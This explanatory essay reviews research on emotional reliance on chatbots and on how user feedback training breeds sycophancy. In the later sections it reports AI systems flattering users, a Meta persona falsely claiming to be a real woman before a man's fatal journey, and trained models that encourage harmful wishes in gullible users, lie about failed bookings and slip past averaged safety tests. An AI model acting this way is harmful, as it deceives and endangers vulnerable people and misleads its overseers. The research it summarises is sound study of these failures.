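A five-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor guide to lasting habits. The best longer study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 met the conditions for the final analysis, and their average age was 40.

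The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. One version used text, one spoke in a neutral, professional voice, and one spoke in a more engaging, expressive voice. Some participants could discuss anything, some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

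Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and, separately, with a human. Shi and colleagues report the percentages, which can add up to more than 100% because people could choose both.

| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
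| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use. Emotional support was the main subject of only about 10% of its conversations, yet the share who would choose AI rose by almost 10 percentage points. Preferences barely changed among people who discussed only non-personal topics, so practical use alone doesn't seem to be enough to shift them. This fits the claim that the conversation has to turn personal first.

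These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whether participants later confided in fewer people. The groups also differed at the start by more than random assignment would normally produce, with 31.6% choosing AI in one and 20.2% in another. Uneven dropout may be one reason. After adjustment for each person's starting preference, the rise in choosing AI was still significantly larger in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal one. The fall in choosing a human was significantly larger only in the personal group.

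The trial's main purpose was to measure four other outcomes with standard questionnaires: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences). The dependence questions covered distress when separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The table gives the regression coefficients, with a dash where there was no significant difference. All the coefficients are adjusted for starting score, and those in the first three columns are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot.

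| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice rather than text | Engaging voice rather than text | Personal rather than open-ended topics | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences are small, and dependence was already low after the first week, averaging 1.45 out of 5. The voice versions had slightly better results than text, although many people had expected them to be the most seductive. This advantage faded among people who talked for longer, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

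The version of the chatbot people used affected how long they spent with it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. If an appealing voice causes dependence by keeping people talking, comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

Personal conversations increased people's willingness to confide in AI the most, but people who had them ended slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Willingness to confide evidently differs from dependence, since someone can be glad to discuss a quarrel with ChatGPT without missing the chatbot the next day. Among heavy users, dependence was more strongly linked to non-personal conversations. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on the chatbot more for decisions than for comfort. The trial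 is therefore better evidence that ordinary use leads to emotional support than that emotional support leads to dependence.

The trial's other limits make it hard to say how a month of using ChatGPT affects people. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use and would have missed anything that developed before then. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours a day.

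### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside the trial

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked for such people among ChatGPT's actual users. The researchers used automatic classifiers, with no human readers, to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who were among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

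Power users showed every sign of emotional involvement more often than other users, some more than twice as often. But most power users weren't emotionally involved either. Among about 6,000 who mainly spoke English, most signs each appeared in fewer than 1% of the typical person's conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

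This fits the low rates of attachment that Anthropic found in Claude conversations and OpenAI later estimated for ChatGPT users. As with delusional beliefs, an average over all users can hide a severe effect on a few.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be distressed if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. Those who called it a friend also showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. Over the following weeks, emotional use stayed level or declined among most power users and increased among a small group. If people who use ChatGPT for tasks commonly became attached to it, emotional use should have increased among more of them, although these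 users were already heavy users when the tracking began.

### Whether heavy use causes loneliness

In the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because the researchers assigned each person's version and topics at random but let participants decide how long to talk.

Suppose a woman moves to a new city and, a year later, knows nobody there and talks to an assistant every evening. Her isolation may have led her to the assistant, or the evenings she spent with it may have kept her from meeting people. Depression could also have caused both. The record of her use would look the same in all three cases.

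The trial contains some evidence for the first two. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. Those who used it more also saw a larger decline in socialising (−0.22), which accounts for about 5%. The second link is stronger, but an illness or a breakup during the month could have caused both changes by keeping people at home with more time to chat.

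Another result seems to contradict both. Participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end. Phang and colleagues suspect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual scores to be closer to average when measured again. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably report more company a month later, with or without a chatbot. Researchers who recruited only isolated people and saw them improve could easily credit the chatbot by mistake.

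Comparisons between voice and text conversations can mislead when people choose which to use. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, most emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The excess disappeared when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, so people who wanted an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice. Similarly, lonely people may choose long conversations.

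Whether loneliness leads to heavy use or heavy use leads to loneliness matters when the user population changes. If lonely people talk to assistants more, a rise in lonely users will increase heavy use, even if the assistant makes nobody lonelier. If heavy use makes people lonely, newcomers with plenty of friends are at risk too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to no chatbot, five minutes a day or an hour a day, and follow them for longer than a month.

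### Emotional use by age

Surveys show who turns to AI for emotional reasons, but they can't establish what causes dependence. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives figures for all American adults, including those who never use chatbots. Dividing each age group's figure by the share of that group that uses chatbots gives an approximate figure for users.

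| Age | Emotional support, all adults | Emotional support, chatbot users | Companionship, all adults | Companionship, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 21% | 6% | 10% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Younger users are about three times as likely as older ones to seek emotional support from chatbots. Higher chatbot use among young people explained much of the age gap in medical questions, but it doesn't fully explain this one. Because there are more adults over 30, they still make up nearly 60% of those who get emotional support from chatbots, after weighting by the size of each age group. A safeguard aimed only at people in their twenties would miss most of the adults who get this support.

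Users have become older on average, but this has probably had little effect on the overall share who seek emotional support. If the rates for users in the table had applied in 2024, the change in users' ages since then would have lowered that share from about 21% to 20%. More people in every age group may have started to confide in chatbots over the same period, which could easily outweigh a one-point fall.

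Results for teenagers depend heavily on the question. 404 Media reported in November 2026 that, in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students surveyed in England used chatbots for mental health support. A student who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could count in Gallup's figures but not in the English one. The countries and ages also differ, so we can't tell from these surveys how much of the gap comes from the wording.

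The little evidence available on the oldest users is mixed. A 2026 survey by the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* found that the oldest people are less likely to use AI, but that those who do are more likely to talk to it for over an hour at a time. These long sessions may reflect slow typing, loneliness or more free time, and older people who adopt AI later may differ from those who use it now.

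A human manner doesn't necessarily attract older people either. In a Singapore study of 140 people aged 60 to 89, participants were less willing to use a chatbot that seemed more human. But willingness to use a chatbot differs from attachment after months of use, and people who dislike the idea could still change their minds, as some did in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

In the four-week trial, older participants ended slightly more dependent on ChatGPT than younger ones who had started with the same score. The coefficient was only 0.02, the analysis was exploratory, and few participants were in their seventies. The relationship with age also differs by outcome. Young adults seek emotional support from AI most often, the oldest Chinese users have long conversations more often, and middle-aged Americans may become slightly more dependent than younger ones given the same instructions. A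 company could therefore infer very little about a user's risk from knowing only that they are 70.

### Isolation, distress and impairment

In an Israeli survey in November 2025, psychological distress had the strongest link with how often people asked AI for emotional help. The survey covered 584 adults aged 18 to 70 who had used a chatbot in the past year. NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), a report in Russian, says that 29.3% of them had asked AI for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, 47% had done so. Young people and women also asked more often, but those links were weaker.

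The survey counted a single conversation the same as daily use and didn't examine whether the conversations helped, so it measures exposure to the risk of dependence, not dependence itself. More than half of the severely distressed users hadn't turned to AI for help, so distress is far from a perfect predictor of who does. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports the same main findings to psychiatrists, who might reasonably start asking patients about chatbots.

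Isolation is also weakly linked to using AI for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship and to disclose personal information. Age was not significantly linked to using it for companionship. Together, age, gender, relationship status, social network size and length of use explained only about 3% of the variation in who used it mainly for companionship. Everyone in the survey already used a companion app, so the difference between isolated people and everyone else may be larger in the general public.

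Loneliness, isolation and distress are different, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of another. Someone can feel lonely in a flat shared with five people, or content with only occasional company. In Gallup's study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person. In the trial, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, which a company would have counted as an improvement if it measured only loneliness and as harm if it measured only socialising. The trial's questionnaires have eight questions on loneliness and six on socialising, so measuring both takes little time.

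How people approach relationships probably matters too. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. The four-week trial found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more and among those who had used companion chatbots before. The researchers measured trust at the end of the trial, when dependence may already have increased it.

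None of these surveys identifies people with cognitive impairment, who may be at risk for a different reason. In 2025 Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had declined after a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. It assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, injured his head and neck, and died a few days later.

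One case can't show how often such things happen, but it does show how an impairment can make an exchange physically dangerous when another user would treat it as a game. A healthy man of the same age might have doubted the address, and a much younger man with a brain injury might not have. The chatbot was also in an app that people use to talk to their families, which gives an easily confused person more reason to assume that someone is at the other end.

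### Benefits

The qualities that may lead to dependence also make assistants useful to people who need support. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) quotes Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. Dolan describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. These students had chosen to start and keep using Replika, and the survey doesn't show whether they would have been lonelier without it.

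For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) reports a researcher's view that AI could help make up for a shortage of clinicians if its advice is sound. Nearly all the English students who used chatbots for mental health support also got help from friends, family or professionals, and about two thirds still wanted more help. Chatbots seem to have supplemented these students' other support, but that may not be true for people who have nobody else.

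The kind of use seems to matter more than the amount. On Character.AI, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. But people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot to them. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship, so this pattern could exist even if the chatbots helped. However, if a chatbot could replace missing friends, companionship use should weaken the link between a small social network and low well-being, and there was no evidence that it did.

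Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 39% of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. Most respondents had never used a chatbot for emotional support, so the survey measures opinions of the practice rather than its effects.

### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

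Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds, and the choice of word affects how serious they seem. In a review covered by Dolan's December 2026 article, the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

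In psychology, attachment has four features: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, gains from them the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. A child shows all four with a parent. Fondness or frequent use alone is not attachment. Someone who enjoys chatting to ChatGPT every evening may show only the first feature, and a person who consults it in a crisis may show only the second.

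To count as addicted, a person has to lose control over a habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue it despite real harm. Using a chatbot to calm down before every exam meets none of these criteria. Without them, researchers could label many ordinary habits, such as phoning one's mother every day, as disorders.

The strongest evidence for something like attachment comes from how users react to separation from a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT one. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed such loss,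 about 20% in the Replika community and 15% in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These posts show real distress among users of both a general-purpose assistant and a companion app. But people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably among its keenest users, and customers also complain when a company changes a product they merely like. Boles reports that the study examined only people's language, without a clinical assessment. The study also couldn't show whether the users who grieved had fewer friends to begin with. De Freitas suspects that both the users' circumstances and the design of the apps played a part.

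The review's set of studies may be incomplete, because it was reconstructed after the records of the original search were lost. The twelve studies are spread across care robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, so they give little information about any one of these. The finding that the evidence falls short also doesn't rule out attachment, particularly since few of the studies set out to test for all four of its features.

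People can become emotionally dependent without full attachment or addiction, so much of the dispute over these terms matters less for safety than it may seem. A man who stops returning his friends' calls because the assistant is easier to talk to has lost support he may need later, even if he could give up the assistant tomorrow without distress. The terms matter more for estimating how common the problem is. A survey that counts anyone who has ever confided in a chatbot will include about a third of users in some populations, while most people in the trial scored near the bottom of the scale on questions about distress and need.

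## How feedback from users changes the model

Users who click the thumbs-up under an answer may help train the next version of the assistant. A lonely man who approves every warm reply and a programmer who never rates anything will both use that version, but only the lonely man's ratings will have influenced it. A change in who uses an assistant can therefore change the model, as well as how much harm a given model does.

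Training with a preference model, also called a reward model, shifts the assistant towards what its raters like. The new version pleases some users and annoys others, which affects who keeps using it and who rates it. Those people then provide the ratings for the next round of training.

### How a slim majority becomes a large shift

Suppose an assistant can answer questions about quarrels either agreeably or frankly, and that people who mainly use it for tasks prefer the agreeable answer 40% of the time, while people who mainly use it for support prefer it 70% of the time. If support users give 20% of the ratings, the agreeable answer wins 46% of comparisons, so training favours the frank one. The agreeable answer's share rises to 55% if support users give half of the ratings, and training then favours it instead.

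The model becomes more agreeable for everyone, including the task users who would prefer a frank assistant, once support users give a third of the ratings. If support users rate five times as often as task users, they reach that share when they are only 9% of users. Kitagawa's method would count this as a rate effect because the model treats every group differently than before, even though the cause is a change in who uses the assistant, not in what any user prefers.

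Training can also turn a slim majority into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's preferences.) Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives the agreeable answer before training and $p'$ the chance afterwards. In a simple case of their model, every agreeable answer earns reward $r_1$, every frank answer earns $r_0$, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Then

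$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \; e^{\beta (r_1 - r_0)}$$

In a standard preference model, a 55% majority for the agreeable answer produces a reward gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If $\beta$ is 7, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about four. A model that gave this answer 20% of the time will then give it about half the time. The same training increases flattery less in a model that rarely flatters people, so a model that gave the agreeable answer 1% of the time will give it only 4% of the time.

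Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Selecting by score therefore favoured honesty on most questions, at least when there was a correct answer.

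Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to like an answer that agrees with it, whereas a paid rater may know the belief is wrong. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, training on users' thumbs-up data will encourage more sycophancy than training on paid raters' comparisons.

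### Training on hearts at Meta

The most detailed account of this kind of training in a public product comes from Meta, which runs the chatbot Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users would heart. They combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, trained models with three different weights on the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to those models.

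| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In some conversations the aggressive version said "bye" at every turn, which shows how training can reinforce behavior that accompanies approval without causing it.

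Very few people supplied the signal. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% rise means going from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. After training, they increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. If Meta had collected new hearts from the aggressive version, even more would have come from these uses, and the next model would have learned more from people who wanted company.

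Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or dependence, so the study can't show that the bubblier model harmed anyone. They did find a conflict between getting hearts and safety, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. People who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it, but the link gives a company a commercial reason to train for hearts.

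### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a repeated cycle in which someone optimises a model on data, and using the model then changes the data.

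Suppose 8% of borrowers would default on the cheapest loans, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. The bank predicts 8%, and 12% default. It retrains its model and predicts 12%, and 14% default. With further retraining, the figures settle at 16%, where the prediction matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it. But twice as many people default as would have on the cheapest loans, so a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model, either. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point to the default rate, the predictions would keep climbing.

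An assistant could settle in a similar way. If flattery drives away the people who dislike it, those who remain will approve of the model, and retraining won't change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later review with the same main title, distinguish learning about a population from steering it. An assistant's approval rating can rise because it suits its users better or because the people it didn't suit have stopped rating it.

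Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. This isn't true of assistants, because their users also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as friends' recommendations or an employer's new software. A company that sees its ratings change can't tell from the ratings alone whether its model caused the change.

There is some evidence that models change who uses and rates them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions, found that some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. The company would no longer receive their opinions of its personal advice. Other people stay with a flattering model on purpose. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model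 every day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people and reported protests against the successor's colder personality. No published study appears to have followed the same raters through several updates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user feedback was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025 and began to withdraw four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

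The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and the company hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

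Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI gave the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

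Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that trial users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, but that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it after the full release. The reaction to a model can evidently depend on which users a company listens to, and on whether they judge one answer at a time or several days of flattery. The company went back to its late March version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well, but it had gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose.

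OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to let some users try models early and comment on them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

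OpenAI also connected the failure with a change in how people use ChatGPT. It wrote that people had started to ask for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. A thumbs-up on code is some evidence that the code works, but on advice about a marriage it mostly shows whether the person liked hearing it. Thumbs-up ratings therefore became a worse guide to quality as more people asked for personal advice.

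### How Claude users rated disempowering conversations

In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in the ratings of another assistant. Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern held for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across topics.

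Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This is unsurprising, because regret was often part of how the classifier recognised these cases. But ratings were above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbour is spying on him may be grateful to the assistant for helping him reach that conclusion. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm only when the user has recognised it.

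These ratings applied to whole conversations, and someone may approve of a long, useful conversation despite one bad piece of advice in it. The researchers also couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer. The result shows that disempowerment potential didn't put people off, which is weaker than showing that they wanted it.

A preference model doesn't have to copy such ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw a disempowering answer, such as a request to settle a moral question on the user's behalf, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best from larger and larger sets of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen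 if the preference model had rewarded disempowerment.

This preference model therefore wasn't skewed in the way the thumbs-up data was, but it didn't correct for that skew either. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from real conversations and the other from artificial prompts. The model that graded the answers also sometimes graded near-identical ones differently, which could hide a modest preference in either direction.

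### Models that single out a minority

In the invented example about quarrels, the model couldn't tell support users from task users, so it gave everyone the answer that got the best feedback on average. A model that can tell users apart can give each kind of user the answers that kind rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how harmful this can be. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model by present standards, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model answered simulated users, other language models supplied the users' feedback, and the researchers trained the model on the answers that got especially good or bad reactions.

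| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the choice | To leave out the risks |
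| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

At first, every simulated user gave this kind of feedback. The researchers then changed the setting about personal problems so that only a minority of users gave it and the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background description, and those for the minority suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

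The model learns to treat vulnerable users differently because doing so gets more reward. If each user approves only of the kind of answer they like, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets it from 2%. A model that distinguishes the two groups gets approval from everyone. Training can produce this behavior without any instruction to find vulnerable people, as long as something in the conversation predicts who will approve.

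Tests that average over users can easily miss such a model. Suppose it gives harmful advice to the whole 2% and nobody else. In a random sample of users, 98% of the answers will be fine, and approval will have gone up. A test made of standard questions may also miss the behaviour, because the questions lack the clues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that this model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

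Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the test scores. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about its bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

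No real users took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if even a small share of real people would reward harmful answers. The risk is also greater with users than with most paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general.

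*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, published in November 2026, reproduced the central result. It trained models on a mixed population of users and found that the models target susceptible users when those users' traits are visible. It contrasts this with training in which the model can't see what a user is after. Developers usually train models for empathy under these conditions, and the risk is that the model becomes more willing to side with everyone, including people who are in the wrong. An average across users would reveal this problem more easily than it would reveal targeting.

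Which of these happens in a commercial assistant depends on how much the model knows about each user, and memory of past conversations adds to that knowledge. OpenAI observed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. A replication with real users would be far more informative, but researchers would have to train a model in a way they expect to harm some of those users.

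### Written principles and direct advice

User ratings are only one part of modern training, which weakens the feedback loop. Sharma and colleagues point out that companies now also train on synthetic data, examples that a model generates from a written statement of how it should behave. That statement stays the same when the users change. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on rules or on other models. They also derive a penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. Anthropic halved sycophancy on relationship questions between two versions of Claude, which shows that a company can reduce the problem when it tries.

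Human feedback is still central to training, according to Sharma and colleagues. Users can also influence a model without their ratings entering its training data. If a company builds several candidates and releases the one that trial users return to most, it has selected for what those users like. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company changed how it uses feedback after the GPT-4o episode and cares more about whether people get what they came for than about how much time they spend. It also says the company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

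That pressure continued after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Written principles can protect a model from its raters' influence only if the company follows them even when usage falls.

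Another objection is that people may, after careful thought, want some of the behavior that researchers count as disempowering. A woman who has spent three weeks considering a job in another city may ask which option the assistant would choose, and be glad of a plain answer. In the preference-model test, a direct answer could count against the assistant, while handing the question back to her would not. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. OpenAI, however, has taken the position that when someone asks about a high-stakes personal decision, such as whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and not give an answer. This can seem evasive to someone who has already thought it through.

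Asking people again later would help distinguish considered preferences from passing ones. If the woman still approves of the advice six months after moving, her thumbs-up was probably not a mistake. The same method would have caught many of the regretted messages in the Claude study. It would work much less well for the man with the neighbour, who may be just as grateful after six months. Long-term satisfaction therefore can't replace an independent check on whether the assistant's claims were true.

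## Why tests built on early users can mislead

Safety tests let companies check their assistants without relying on whether users liked the answers. In a typical test, testers give the model a set of prompts, a judge decides which answers are acceptable, and the company compares the share that pass with a threshold it has set. But whoever chose the prompts, the judge and the threshold had some kind of user in mind, and in many tests still in use, that user resembles the technical enthusiasts of 2023.

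### The parts of a safety test

The topics and wording of a test's prompts limit which failures it can find. A set of coding questions and attempts to get banned content won't show how the model answers someone asking about two medicines. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a safe answer to a benchmark prompt doesn't establish that the model will answer safely when someone phrases the same request differently. Newcomers may phrase things in ways that early users didn't.

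Many tests last only one or a few exchanges, roughly like the conversations people have when they try out a new model, but emotional dependence and delusional beliefs develop over many exchanges. Short and long tests can also give different results for the same model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in conversations of several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the danger can typically be seen only in the conversation as a whole.

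When a test prompt doesn't indicate who sent it, the judge grading the answer has to imagine the sender. Most adults who ask "How can I lose five kilos by Saturday?" are just being foolish, but the same question is alarming if the sender has an eating disorder. A judge who pictures a healthy, well-informed adult will pass answers that could harm other users. OpenAI tests its models separately for users under 18, with stricter limits on subjects such as emotional reliance, so an answer that passes for an adult can fail for a teenager.

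Language models now often judge the responses in safety tests. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) argues that these judges inherit demographic and cultural biases from the narrow sets of human ratings that developers used to train and check them. New test prompts don't remove these biases, because a judge can still apply the opinions of a few early raters to conversations from a much broader public.

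Passing scores also become less informative over time. By the time it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had found that recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard test for banned content, and that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. Models that handled nearly every request in that test could still fail on new ones.

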